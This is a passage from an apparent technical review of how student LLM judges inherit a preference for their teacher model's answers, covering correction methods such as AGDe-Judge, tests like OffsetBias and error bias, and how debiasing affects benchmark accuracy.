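| Weight merging | No | None | None, though a few help to set α |
| Weighted panel | Yes | A verdict from each extra judge | Known answers, to set the weights |
| Bias detector | Yes | About 6.6 seconds and a quarter of a cent, plus any new verdicts | Correct answers for the training items |
| Self-critique | Yes | A critique and a second verdict | None |
| UDA | Yes | Embeddings and the judge's own answer to each prompt | None, but training needs several judges |
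| Same-family term | Yes | Almost none | Human verdicts, or at least a second judge |
| Calibration | Only if it returns probabilities | Almost none | A held-out set, preferably with human verdicts |

For an open student judge that will make millions of judgments, merging is a practical first step because it adds nothing to the running cost. If the judge is closed and the bias is easy to name, such as a preference for citations, self-critique or a warning is simpler than a detector and did better in the newer tests. A panel makes sense when each decision is important enough to justify paying for several verdicts, but the trainer should first check whether the best judge does as well alone.

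A preference for related models is harder to describe in a prompt, and contextual calibration has worked best against it so far. With a few hundred human verdicts, a trainer could estimate the correction directly. But calibration, like flipping a verdict in the training data, leaves the written reasons unchanged. That is acceptable for a leaderboard, which uses only the verdicts, but not for a judge whose reasons people will read or another model will learn from.

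## Testing whether the bias has gone

How often a judge picks the teacher's answers depends on its preference for the teacher, how good those answers are, and how well it spots faults. A useful test of whether a correction worked has to separate these three factors.

Liu and colleagues used two tests. In the first, they measured the judge's accuracy on the part of OffsetBias in which GPT-4 wrote every worse answer, and treated low accuracy as a sign of bias. In the second, they used the part of MT-Bench that pairs a GPT-4 answer with one from another model, and compared how often the judge and people chose GPT-4's answer.

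### What the OffsetBias score measures

Untrained Mistral scored 0.322 on OffsetBias, but it should have scored about 0.5 if the test measured only what a student inherits from its teacher. AGDe-Judge's best score, 0.391, is also worse than guessing. A high score wouldn't prove that a judge is unbiased either, because a judge that always rejected GPT-4's answers would score 1.0.

The scores are low partly because of how Park and colleagues selected the pairs. They discarded every pair that GPT-3.5-Turbo and a judge based on Llama-3-8B both got right. Suppose each of these judges was right on 70% of the original pairs and their errors were independent. Both would be right on 49% of the pairs, leaving 51% in the dataset. GPT-3.5 would then be right on 21 of every 51 remaining pairs, or 41%, even if it had no preference for GPT-4. A new judge's accuracy would drop less, depending on how closely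 its errors matched those of the two filtering judges. GPT-3.5 was also an auxiliary model in AGDe-Judge, so a student trained on its text may do unusually badly on these pairs.

A judge can also fail because it misses the planted fault. If it always rejects an answer in which it finds the fault, its score is

score = s + (1 − s)(1 − g)

where s is the share of pairs in which it finds the fault, and g is how often it picks GPT-4's answer when it doesn't. With s = 0.20 and g = 0.85, the score is 0.32, about the same as untrained Mistral's. Raising s to 0.28 would increase the score to 0.39, and so would lowering g to 0.76. Only the lower g could reflect a weaker preference for GPT-4. The overlap between AGDe-Judge's flaw prompt and the planted faults may well have raised s.

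Another test also shows that a judge can do badly on tricky pairs for reasons unrelated to GPT-4. Park and colleagues tested Auto-J, which learned from GPT-4, on LLMBar. It was right 47.9% of the time on the part where GPT-4 wrote the bad answers, but only 18.5% of the time on the part people built by hand. Each part has fewer than 100 test cases, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

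A student that learned to favour GPT-3.5's style from the auxiliary model would do better on the pairs whose good answer came from GPT-3.5, even if it still preferred GPT-4 to every other model. Such a preference is unlikely to explain most of AGDe-Judge's gain, because most of the gain also appeared with Qwen2.5 as the auxiliary model.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many OffsetBias pairs they used. The maximum is 7,460, the number of pairs in the dataset with a bad answer from GPT-4. They drew 1,000 items from each of their standard benchmarks and may have done the same here. For a score of 0.391, the standard error would be 0.6 percentage points with all 7,460 pairs, 1.5 with 1,000 and 3.5 with 200. The 7-point gain over untrained Mistral would be clear with 1,000 pairs or more, but not with 200. The 1.8-point difference between the two auxiliary models would exceed two standard errors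 only with close to the full set.

These standard errors cover the choice of test pairs and the randomness in the judge's output, which Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0. They leave out variation between training runs, which a larger test set can't reduce.

### Errors in both directions

OffsetBias can't detect overcorrection, because rejecting the teacher's answer is always right. The error-bias measure of Li and colleagues covers both directions, with human verdicts as the ground truth:

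error bias = N(judge picks target, other answer wins) / N(other answer wins) − N(judge picks other answer, target wins) / N(target wins)

Here N is a number of pairs, and the target is the model the judge may favour, which could also be a student judge's teacher.

The table shows four invented judges. Each compares 100 pairs in which the teacher's answer is worse and 100 in which it is better.

| Judge | Rejects the teacher's bad answers | Rejects the teacher's good answers | Error bias | Accuracy |
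|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the teacher | 40% | 10% | +50 points | 65% |
| Overcorrected | 90% | 60% | −50 points | 65% |
| Fair and skilled | 80% | 20% | 0 | 80% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

A test like OffsetBias measures only the second column, so it would rank the overcorrected judge first, even though that judge rejects most of the teacher's good answers. Error bias shows this problem but can't distinguish the fair judge from the one that guesses, so a report should also give accuracy.

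The filtered MT-Bench test includes pairs that GPT-4 should win, but comparing overall win rates can still mislead. Suppose people prefer GPT-4's answer in 80 of 100 pairs. One judge wrongly picks GPT-4 in 10 of the 20 pairs it should lose and wrongly rejects it in 10 of the 80 it should win. GPT-4's win rate is 80%, matching the human figure, but the judge's error bias, the difference between its two error rates, is 50 − 12.5 = 37.5 points. A second judge errs on 20% of each group. It picks GPT-4 in 64 + 4 = 68 pairs, 12 fewer than people do, but its error bias is zero. A correction that only made a judge less accurate could therefore lower GPT-4's win rate and be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

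Mistaken labels can distort error bias too. Suppose the teacher's answer really is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and the human labels are wrong for 10% of those pairs and 10% of the other 20. There would then be 26 labelled wins for the other answer, 8 of them mistaken. A perfect judge would appear to make errors on 8 of these 26 pairs (31%) but on only 2 of the 74 labelled wins for the teacher (3%), giving it an error bias of 28 points.

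When the target usually loses, mistaken labels instead make the judge's bias look smaller than it is. If Vicuna and Alpaca lost most of their comparisons, GPT-4's bias towards them would be larger than the 17.8 points Li and colleagues reported. Comparing two judges on the same labelled pairs removes much of this distortion.

### Comparing with an equally bad answer

Even with perfect labels, a high error rate on the teacher's losing pairs might only mean that those pairs are hard. The control that Roytburg and colleagues use for self-preference allows for this. On questions where the judge's own answer and another model's are both worse than a reference answer R, they compute

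Δ(x) = s(x, judge's answer, R) − s(x, other model's answer, R)

where s(x, A, R) is the probability that the judge picks answer A over R on question x. If several other models also gave a worse answer, the researchers average over them. They then run a paired t-test on the differences.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, which differed by only 0.3 points from the average it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and other models' 42.7%, leaving 19.3 points of self-preference. Without the comparison to other models' wrong answers, both judges would have seemed to favour themselves.

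Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, but judges differed widely. On MATH-500, the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of about 99%, partly because several judges supported their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points, though it had only 20 to test.

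GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on news summaries. In one of the two datasets, it supported its own losing summaries 22.8 points less than other models' losing summaries. This doesn't establish that GPT-4 is an unbiased teacher, because the other models' summaries may have been better than its own. The control ensures that both summaries are worse than the reference, but not that they are worse by the same amount. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they matched answers more strictly, by requiring the same wrong answer or by using only models of similar overall accuracy. Summaries are harder to match this way because they have no single wrong answer to share.

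The same design works for a student judge if the trainer replaces the judge's own bad answer with the teacher's. The trainer measures how often the student picks the teacher's bad answer over the reference, and how often it picks an equally bad answer from an unrelated model over the same reference. Repeating the test on a second student, taught by another model, shows how much of the difference between the two rates comes from the teacher. The percentages below are invented.

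| Judge | Picks the teacher's bad answer | Picks the unrelated model's bad answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of this teacher | 62% | 48% | 14 points |
| Student of another teacher | 53% | 47% | 6 points |

Both students favour the teacher's bad answers, perhaps because those answers are longer or their faults are harder to find. The remaining 8 points depend on which model taught the judge, so they are the result that matters for studying inheritance. Anyone who wants a fair leaderboard should also investigate the other 6, because any favouritism in them would distort the ranking too.

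Liu and colleagues didn't run this test, and Roytburg and colleagues applied theirs only to judges' own answers. OffsetBias contains data for a version of it. Claude 3 Opus wrote 1,044 of the bad answers and GPT-4 wrote 4,398, under the same kinds of instruction. Liu and colleagues removed the Claude pairs but could have used them as the control. If GPT-4's student did worse on GPT-4's bad answers than on Claude's, and GPT-3.5's student showed no such gap, authorship would be a good explanation. With scores around 0.35, the standard error of each student's gap would be about 1.6 percentage points.

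The comparison also needs pairs in which the teacher's answer and the unrelated model's answer both beat the reference. If a corrected student rejects the teacher's good answers more often than the unrelated model's, the correction is too strong.

### Answers of equal quality

Another test uses pairs in which neither answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* describes such a test for a judge's bias toward its own answers. Twenty models answered 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25, for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged all the scores for each answer and treated two answers to the same prompt as equal if their averages were within 0.25 of each other.

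Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It judged every pair in both orders, and its own answer counted as a win only if the model chose it both times. For a baseline, the same model judged pairs of answers from two other models, all about as good as its own. The researchers designated one answer in each pair as the target and measured how often the model chose it both times.

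self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − baseline rate

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its self-preference was −22.9 points. The two judges differ by 53.6 points, but both might seem fair on ordinary benchmarks.

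Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for style or length, although the researchers say it does. Their formula includes each pair of other models in the baseline twice, with a different answer as the target each time. A judge that prefers long answers picks the longer one both times, so the target wins once and loses once, and the baseline stays at 50% however strong the preference is. If this judge also writes long answers, it will usually choose its own, and the test will record this as self-preference. The baseline does correct for inconsistency. For example, a judge whose choice changes with the order of the answers on 20% of pairs has a baseline of 40%.

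When the pairs include a teacher's answers, a better baseline is to have another teacher's student judge the same equal-quality pairs. Any preference the two students share then cancels out. Choosing answers of similar length also helps, because Park and colleagues found that length began to affect their baseline judge's accuracy when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one.

The equal-quality rule also needs checking against human judgment. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by perceived quality, and their majority groupings agreed with the rule on 79.8% of pairs. This was a hard test because the researchers chose answers with close scores. The figure is difficult to interpret without knowing how many pairs were judged equal. If the experts and the rule had each called 70% of the pairs unequal, they would have agreed on 58% by chance.

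The two scoring models often disagreed by more than the threshold. Their scores for the same answer were within 0.25 of each other only 48.4% of the time, and the average gap was 0.54. Averaging the two scores reduces the error, but if the models' errors were independent, the difference between two answers' average scores would still have a standard error of at least 0.4, which is larger than the threshold.

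This noise is a particular problem when the teacher is strong. Suppose the teacher's answers have an average true quality of 9 and a weaker model's average 8. For both models, the standard deviation is 0.5 for true quality and 0.4 for scoring error. If both answers to a prompt score 8.5, the teacher's score is probably too low and the other model's too high. Their expected true qualities are about 8.7 and 8.3. A fair judge should therefore choose the teacher's answer more than half the time, but the test would count this as favouritism.

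MT-Bench has human-labelled pairs that don't need this scoring step, because its raters could declare a tie. Liu and colleagues removed the ties when they prepared their benchmarks, but the ties involving GPT-4 would make a useful extra test. A fair judge should choose GPT-4's answer in about half of them. A student that inherited GPT-4's preference for its own answers should choose them more than half the time, and more often than another teacher's student does.

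### Who supplies the ground truth

When a model supplies the ground truth, the test can miss any preference that model shares with the teacher. Suppose GPT-5 and Gemini both overrate GPT-4's answers by half a point. When they give a GPT-4 answer and another answer equal scores, the GPT-4 answer is really half a point worse. A fair judge will tend to prefer the other answer and look biased against GPT-4. A judge that overrates GPT-4's answers by the same half point will choose each answer about half the time and pass the test.

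Other tests face the same problem. Roytburg and colleagues took the majority verdict of three language models as ground truth for translation and other open-ended tasks, and used GPT-5 for news summaries. They recommend human labels for future work. In OffsetBias, Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to check that the answers with planted faults were wrong, and discarded those it accepted. The test may therefore lack the faulty answers that GPT-4 mistakenly approved.

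A basic safeguard is to keep the model used for testing out of training. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a system that ranks children's stories by how well they reflect a given culture. One judge scores stories for training. A second judge scores them only for the final evaluation, and plays no part in training, deciding when to stop training, tuning prompts and thresholds, or choosing between models. The two judges also come from different model families, such as Yi and Llama.

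Under this rule, neither GPT-4 nor the auxiliary model can be used to test AGDe-Judge, because both shaped its training data. The human verdicts in MT-Bench satisfy the rule, at least for the final evaluation. To follow it, Liu and colleagues would also have had to choose their filter threshold on separate data.

Using different models as teacher and tester prevents a student from scoring well just by copying its tester. The tester still isn't independent of the teacher, because models from different companies share many errors. Nahhas and colleagues also compared their judges with human-curated stories, and using separate models doesn't replace that check.

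*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between screening a judge and validating it. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to write training examples for two small models that coach dental hygiene students, and five judges then scored the trained models. To check whether any judge favoured answers from its own model family, or from models trained on its family's text, they compared its score gaps with those of a control judge. They also varied the amount of training text, because a preference for its source should affect the scores more as the amount grows.

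DeShong and colleagues found that no judge met their criteria for bias. They don't treat this as proof of fairness, because the judges could agree with one another and still share a bias. They haven't yet carried out the last stage of their procedure, in which experts grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores.

Varying GPT-4's share of the training data would also strengthen a test of a student judge. A trainer could replace a quarter, half and then all of another teacher's records with GPT-4's, keeping the questions and answers the same. If the student's preference for GPT-4's answers rose steadily with that share, chance variation between training runs would be a less likely explanation.

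### A test protocol

The trainer should decide in advance how much remaining bias is acceptable, for example an error bias between −5 and +5 points. The trainer should conclude that the bias has gone only if the whole confidence interval falls inside that range, because an interval that merely includes zero could also come from a test that was too small.

1. **Test both directions.** Include pairs that the teacher's answer should win, pairs it should lose and ties. Report both error rates, the error bias and the accuracy. For each group, add matching pairs in which an unrelated model's answer replaces the teacher's.

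2. **Train a comparison student with another teacher.** Give the second teacher the same questions and answers, and train its student from the same base model with the same settings. Test the untrained base model as well. The comparison student shows which preferences depend on the teacher, and the base model shows which were there before training.

3. **Use human labels for the final result.** Raters shouldn't know who wrote each answer or what any judge decided. If a judge errs on 20% of both the winning and the losing pairs, it takes about 490 pairs in each group to get a 95% interval of ±5 points. A strong teacher loses few comparisons, so the losing pairs are the harder ones to collect. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, GPT-4 lost about one comparison in eight, and at that rate finding 490 losing pairs would take nearly 4,000 labelled pairs.

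4. **Repeat the training.** Suppose scores vary by 3 points (one standard deviation) between otherwise identical training runs. The difference between two methods then has a standard error of 4.2 points with one run each and 1.9 with five. A 7-point gain would be only 1.7 standard errors in the first case but 3.7 in the second, before allowing for the choice of test pairs.

5. **Try a teacher that played no part in designing the method.** Liu and colleagues used only GPT-4 as the teacher whose bias they tried to correct. The prompts and threshold should stay fixed when the trainer switches to a teacher from another family. The test pairs should then include that teacher's answers, along with answers from newer models that the judge will compare in use.

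## The cost in benchmark accuracy

A correction can pass a careful bias test and still lower a judge's score on ordinary benchmarks. Sometimes the score falls because the judge has become worse at judging, but it can also fall because some of the judge's correct verdicts depended on the bias.

### How a bias can raise a score

Suppose a judge with no preference for the teacher picks the better answer with probability a. A preference of size d raises this to a + d when the teacher's answer is better and lowers it to a − d when the other answer is better. If the teacher's answer is better in a share s of the pairs, then

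accuracy = s(a + d) + (1 − s)(a − d) = a + d(2s − 1)

With a = 0.7, d = 0.1 and s = 0.8, the biased judge scores 0.76 and the fair one 0.70. Removing the bias lowers the score by 6 points, although the judge can still tell good answers from bad just as well as before. At s = 0.5 both judges score 0.70, and at s = 0.2 the biased judge drops to 0.64.

The effect can be much larger in real data. In Wataoka and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with Chatbot Arena voters on 94.5% of the pairs where its own answer won and 42.5% of those where it lost, which gives a = 0.685 and d = 0.26. Its answer won 88% of the pairs, so its overall accuracy was also about 88%. With the same a and no preference for its own answers, it would have scored 68.5%. This comparison probably overstates the loss in accuracy, because mistaken votes inflate the estimate of d.

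When a judge can't tell which answer is better, favoring one model makes the judge more accurate as long as that model is the stronger one. GPT-4 beat most of its rivals in 2023 but would lose to nearly any leading model of 2026. If GPT-4 won only 10% of its comparisons, the biased judge in the example would score 0.62, and removing the bias would raise that by 8 points. Debiasing can therefore lower a judge's accuracy on old benchmarks even if it would raise it on current models.

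The effect shrinks when only some of the test pairs include the teacher's answers. If the share of such pairs is c, the bias adds c × d(2s − 1) to benchmark accuracy. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes the human votes in MT-Bench, which compare six models, including GPT-4. If all pairings were equally common, GPT-4 would appear in a third of them, and the 6-point advantage would shrink to 2 points.

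Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve the problem. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) recommends Cohen's κ, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. When the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, κ is 2 × accuracy − 1. The biased judge gets 0.52 and the fair one 0.40, so the biased judge still ranks higher. A better summary is the average of two accuracies, one for the pairs the teacher should win and one for those it should lose. Both judges score 0.70 on this measure.

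### AGDe-Judge and the simpler methods

The table below compares Liu and colleagues' full method with several simpler ones. All the students started from Mistral-7B-Instruct. RewardBench has its own column, and the last column is the average of MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and JudgeLM. People gave or checked the verdicts in all four benchmarks.

| Training | Auxiliary model | OffsetBias | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | Three-test average |
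|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's data | None | 0.182 | 0.962 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| Auxiliary model's data | GPT-3.5 | 0.269 | 0.931 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| Auxiliary model's data | Qwen2.5 | 0.360 | 0.915 | 0.702 | 0.678 |
| Both sets, mixed | GPT-3.5 | 0.194 | 0.953 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Both sets, mixed | Qwen2.5 | 0.335 | 0.926 | 0.713 | 0.668 |
| GPT-4's data, filtered by margin | GPT-3.5 | 0.207 | 0.964 | 0.754 | 0.690 |
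| GPT-4's data, filtered by margin | Qwen2.5 | 0.204 | 0.961 | 0.747 | 0.684 |
| Weight merging | GPT-3.5 | 0.293 | 0.941 | 0.707 | 0.688 |
| Weight merging | Qwen2.5 | 0.340 | 0.942 | 0.742 | 0.689 |
| Full AGDe-Judge | GPT-3.5 | 0.391 | 0.947 | 0.744 | 0.702 |
| Full AGDe-Judge | Qwen2.5 | 0.373 | 0.945 | 0.748 | 0.700 |

The full method roughly doubles the OffsetBias score of the student trained with GPT-4 as teacher. RewardBench falls only slightly, by 1.5 points with GPT-3.5 as the auxiliary model and by 1.7 with Qwen2.5, and the other standard scores all rise. Preference-Bench, which the table omits, rises from 0.721 to 0.832 with GPT-3.5 and 0.833 with Qwen2.5.

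Liu and colleagues emphasise the comparison with GPT-4's student, but the student taught only by Qwen2.5 is a harder baseline. It scores 0.360 on OffsetBias, 1.3 points below the full method, and was trained without GPT-4 data, filtering or rewriting. Most of the improvement on the bias test therefore comes from replacing GPT-4 as the teacher. The full method is better mainly in accuracy, with gains of 3.0 points on RewardBench, 4.6 on UltraFeedback, 4.3 on Chatbot Arena and 2.4 on JudgeLM. It ties on MT-Bench and loses 1.9 points on Preference-Bench. With this auxiliary model, AGDe-Judge is best described as recovering some of GPT-4's usefulness as a teacher without much of its bias.

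The result is different for GPT-3.5, whose own student scores only 0.269 on OffsetBias. The full method scores 12 points higher, so filtering and rewriting do much more than swap one teacher for another.

When Qwen2.5 is the auxiliary model, weight merging also comes close to the full method, within 3.3 points on OffsetBias and about 1 point on the three-test average. It doesn't require training a third model or rewriting reasons. Plain mixing has poor accuracy with either auxiliary model, probably because the student is trained on the same pair twice, sometimes with opposite verdicts.

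The three students trained only on GPT-4's text scored between 0.961 and 0.964 on RewardBench, with or without a filter. No merged judge and no student trained on the auxiliary model's text scored above 0.953. Much of the loss seems to come from the auxiliary model's text, however the trainer introduces it.

### Filtering and rewriting apart

Liu and colleagues also ran each stage of the method alone, with GPT-3.5 as the auxiliary model.

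| Test | Neither | Filtered verdicts only | Rewritten reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 0.182 | 0.274 | 0.335 | 0.391 |
| RewardBench | 0.962 | 0.946 | 0.930 | 0.947 |
| MT-Bench | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.679 | 0.715 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.583 | 0.593 | 0.592 | 0.598 |
| JudgeLM | 0.760 | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.792 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.735 | 0.712 | 0.725 | 0.744 |
| Preference-Bench | 0.721 | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.832 |

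On OffsetBias, the two stages gain 9.2 and 15.3 points separately and 20.9 together, so their effects almost fully add up. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting matters more for reducing bias and filtering more for accuracy. The scores support the claim about bias better than the one about accuracy. Filtering alone beats rewriting alone on four of the six standard tests, but one of those leads is only 0.1 points, and rewriting wins on JudgeLM and UltraFeedback.

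The filter-only student learned from GPT-3.5's filtered records as well as GPT-4's, so comparing it with the student trained on GPT-4's filtered records alone roughly shows the effect of adding the auxiliary model's records. OffsetBias rises from 0.207 to 0.274, while RewardBench falls by 1.8 points, JudgeLM by 2.5 and UltraFeedback by 4.2. Rewriting the reasons also helps accuracy, at least when it follows the filter. It recovers all of the loss on JudgeLM and most of it on UltraFeedback, but almost none on RewardBench.

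### Which differences are large enough to trust

If two judges each score near 0.7 on different sets of 1,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the statistics for comparing models in this way.

Comparing two judges on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs where exactly one judge is right affect the difference in accuracy. If those pairs are a fraction q of all n pairs, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/n), or 1.4 points when q = 0.2 and n = 1,000. The 3.2-point gain on JudgeLM with GPT-3.5 would then be more than two standard errors, and the 1.5-point gain on MT-Bench would be about one.

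Scores near the top of the scale allow finer comparisons because they limit how often one model can be right where the other is wrong. On RewardBench, GPT-4's student and the full method with GPT-3.5 could differ in this way on at most 9.1% of pairs. If they differed on 5%, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and the 1.5-point fall would be about two standard errors. If they differed on 9.1%, the fall would be 1.6 standard errors. Liu and colleagues report only the totals, so the fall might be real or might be due to chance.

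MT-Bench results deserve extra caution because all the pairs come from 80 questions. A judge that misunderstands one question can get a dozen pairs wrong. With m pairs per question and a correlation ρ between errors on the same question, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For m = 12.5 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is about 1.5, which raises the standard error from 1.4 points to 2.1. Preference-Bench has the same problem to a lesser degree, with 2,000 pairs from 200 questions.

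Averaged over MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and JudgeLM, the full method scores about 2 points higher than GPT-4's student with either auxiliary model. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2, assuming the two judges' results are independent. This is moderate evidence that the method doesn't reduce accuracy on these tests and may raise it. The comparison doesn't account for variation between training runs or for the advantage of choosing the filter threshold on the same tests.

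### Benchmarks that contain the teacher

A benchmark is harder to interpret if the teacher wrote some of its answers or supplied its verdicts. GPT-4 did at least one of these in every test Liu and colleagues used.

| Test | Source of the answers | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-Bench | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and open models | GPT-4 |
| JudgeLM | 11 open models, plus reference answers | GPT-4, with human corrections |
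| RewardBench | Many models, including GPT-4, and people | Earlier datasets, with human checks |
| MT-Bench | Six models, including GPT-4 | People |
| Chatbot Arena | Many models, including GPT-4 | People |

GPT-4's verdicts cause the more serious problem, because a test that uses them as labels can penalise a judge for being right. Suppose 5% of the labels wrongly favour GPT-4's answer. A student that copies these mistakes gets full credit for them. A corrected judge that avoids them all loses 5 points on the benchmark, even though its real accuracy rises by 5 points.

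UltraFeedback's labels may favor GPT-4's own answers. According to *AIR* (2025), each prompt has four answers from models that include GPT-4, and GPT-4 scores them all. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that in the paired version, the answer with the highest overall score becomes the preferred one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three. If GPT-4 overrates its own answers even slightly, they will be labeled as preferred too often. A lower UltraFeedback score could then mean that a judge had lost either skill or GPT-4's bias. A higher score is just as hard to interpret. The student with the highest score in the main comparison, 0.754, was trained only on GPT-4's filtered records and did poorly on OffsetBias.

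Preference-Bench also uses GPT-4's verdicts, but they can't favour GPT-4 over another model, because GPT-4 wrote every answer. Scores on the benchmark seem sensitive to the set-up. Before any training as a judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 79.4% when Kim and colleagues tested it and 66.9% when Liu and colleagues tested a later version. That 12.5-point gap is larger than the full method's gain over GPT-4's student.

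How much JudgeLM's test labels reflect GPT-4's preferences depends on which labels a researcher uses. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists GPT-4 as the source of the labels, while Zhu and colleagues checked and re-annotated them by hand. Liu and colleagues used a subset that people had validated. Reviewers who start from GPT-4's verdict may still accept it in close cases, so some of its preferences could remain in the checked labels.

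MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena have human verdicts, so a fall in accuracy on them is easier to interpret. Some ambiguity remains because GPT-4 usually won in both and the accuracy formula still applies. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, when judging, gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, though they considered their data too limited to establish self-preference.

### The fall on RewardBench

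RewardBench is the only standard test on which the full method did worse than GPT-4's student. The benchmark's contents suggest that the loss of a helpful bias does not explain this result. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of each part. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the right answers in 100 easy chat pairs, where the wrong answers came from the much weaker Alpaca 7B. GPT-4 wrote or helped create the wrong answers in 139 pairs from LLMBar, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in 447 mathematics pairs.

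In these parts, GPT-4's answer is the wrong one in 586 pairs and the right one in 100, out of about 3,000 pairs in the whole benchmark. A preference of d = 0.1 for its answers would lower the total score by about 1.6 points, so removing the preference should raise the score. The expected effect is close to zero if we leave out the mathematics pairs, where the style may differ from GPT-4's usual one. The estimate is rough because other parts also contain unknown numbers of GPT-4 answers, among both the right and the wrong answers. Still, it gives no reason to think that a preference for GPT-4 was inflating the score of GPT-4's student.

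A broader preference for polished, detailed answers might have raised the judge's score, especially on the easy chat pairs. The order of the answers is another possible cause. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench stores the right answer first in every pair, and they randomised the order before testing. In the original order, a judge that tends to pick the first answer gets a higher score without judging any better. A correction that weakened this tendency would then appear to reduce accuracy.

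Liu and colleagues don't report whether they shuffled the pairs, and their scores are surprisingly high. GPT-4's 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.962. The best of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.956, and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.829. Lambert and colleagues report an overall score of 72.4% for *Prometheus 2*, another 7-billion-parameter judge built on Mistral and trained on GPT-4's text. They weight the categories differently, but its highest score in any category was 85.5%, so no weighting could bring its overall score near 0.96.

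Either unshuffled pairs or a sample made up mostly of easy pairs would explain the high scores. The training data make the first explanation more likely. Liu and colleagues used about 3,400 Auto-J records, roughly the number in the dataset before its creators added copies with the answers swapped, so their students may have lacked this usual protection against position bias. Rerunning the saved judges with the answers in both orders would take little work and would show whether answer order raised the scores. Until someone does this, the fall of 1.5 to 1.7 points is weak evidence of lost skill.

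### Corrections that do reduce accuracy

Some corrections make judges worse. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested prompts that warn a judge against being swayed by citations, using pairs of answers in which only the worse one has citations. As the prompts became stricter, judges chose the cited answer less often, but some also began wrongly declaring ties. Compared with no warning, the harshest one, used as a stress test, lowered Claude's rate of picking the better answer by 89 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 98. A different judging procedure reversed much of this drop, so the drop came from the prompt and was avoidable.

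A benchmark that discards the judge's ties would hide such a loss, so a trainer should count a tie as a failure whenever the human picked a winner.

Other corrections raise accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared debiasing strategies for five models on 400 MT-Bench items and found five statistically significant improvements, from 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The remaining gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were too small to confirm with that sample. Results also varied on older language tasks, where some methods lowered ordinary accuracy and confidence regularisation barely changed it. Trainers therefore have to measure the effect on accuracy for each method and each judge.

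### Newer benchmarks and newer teachers

Differences of a point or two on MT-Bench are also weak evidence of how judges compare on harder material. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested scored between 0.788 and 0.851 on MT-Bench but between 0.645 and 0.964 on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct verdicts. GPT-4o scored 0.832 on MT-Bench and 0.667 on JudgeBench. AGDe-Judge has no published result on JudgeBench, so its effect on that kind of judging is unknown.

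The choice of base model can matter more than the correction. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.810 on MT-Bench as an ordinary chat model, while AGDe-Judge's two versions scored 0.715 and 0.716. The samples differ because Liu and colleagues used only the first round of each conversation, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 9 percentage points.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new human prompts, which lowers the risk that a judge has already trained on them. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes most of the benchmark's 1,865 cases as having one right answer and three wrong ones. A judge that prefers the right answer to each wrong one 90% of the time would pick it from all four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

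RM-Bench is closer to the problem of teacher preference. *RM-R1* (2025) describes it as a test of sensitivity to small differences in content and resistance to stylistic bias, across chat, safety, mathematics and code. A correction that works should improve accuracy where style favours the wrong answer, without losing as much where style favours the right one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) extends judge testing to several languages. To measure a preference for the teacher on any of these benchmarks, a trainer would also need to know which model wrote each answer.

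No published study appears to have repeated the AGDe-Judge comparison with a teacher from 2026. Liu and colleagues name Claude and DeepSeek as teachers still to be tested. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) is the nearest recent parallel. It gave two teachers opposite preferences between demographic groups, then trained students on each teacher's answers to 5,000 ordinary task questions per dataset. Although the data contained no explicit opinions about the groups, the students' preferences differed in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination tested. The size of the difference depended on the teacher's earlier training, the task and the student. This makes it plausible that judges inherit preferences from newer teachers, but the students weren't judges and the preference wasn't for the teacher's own answers.

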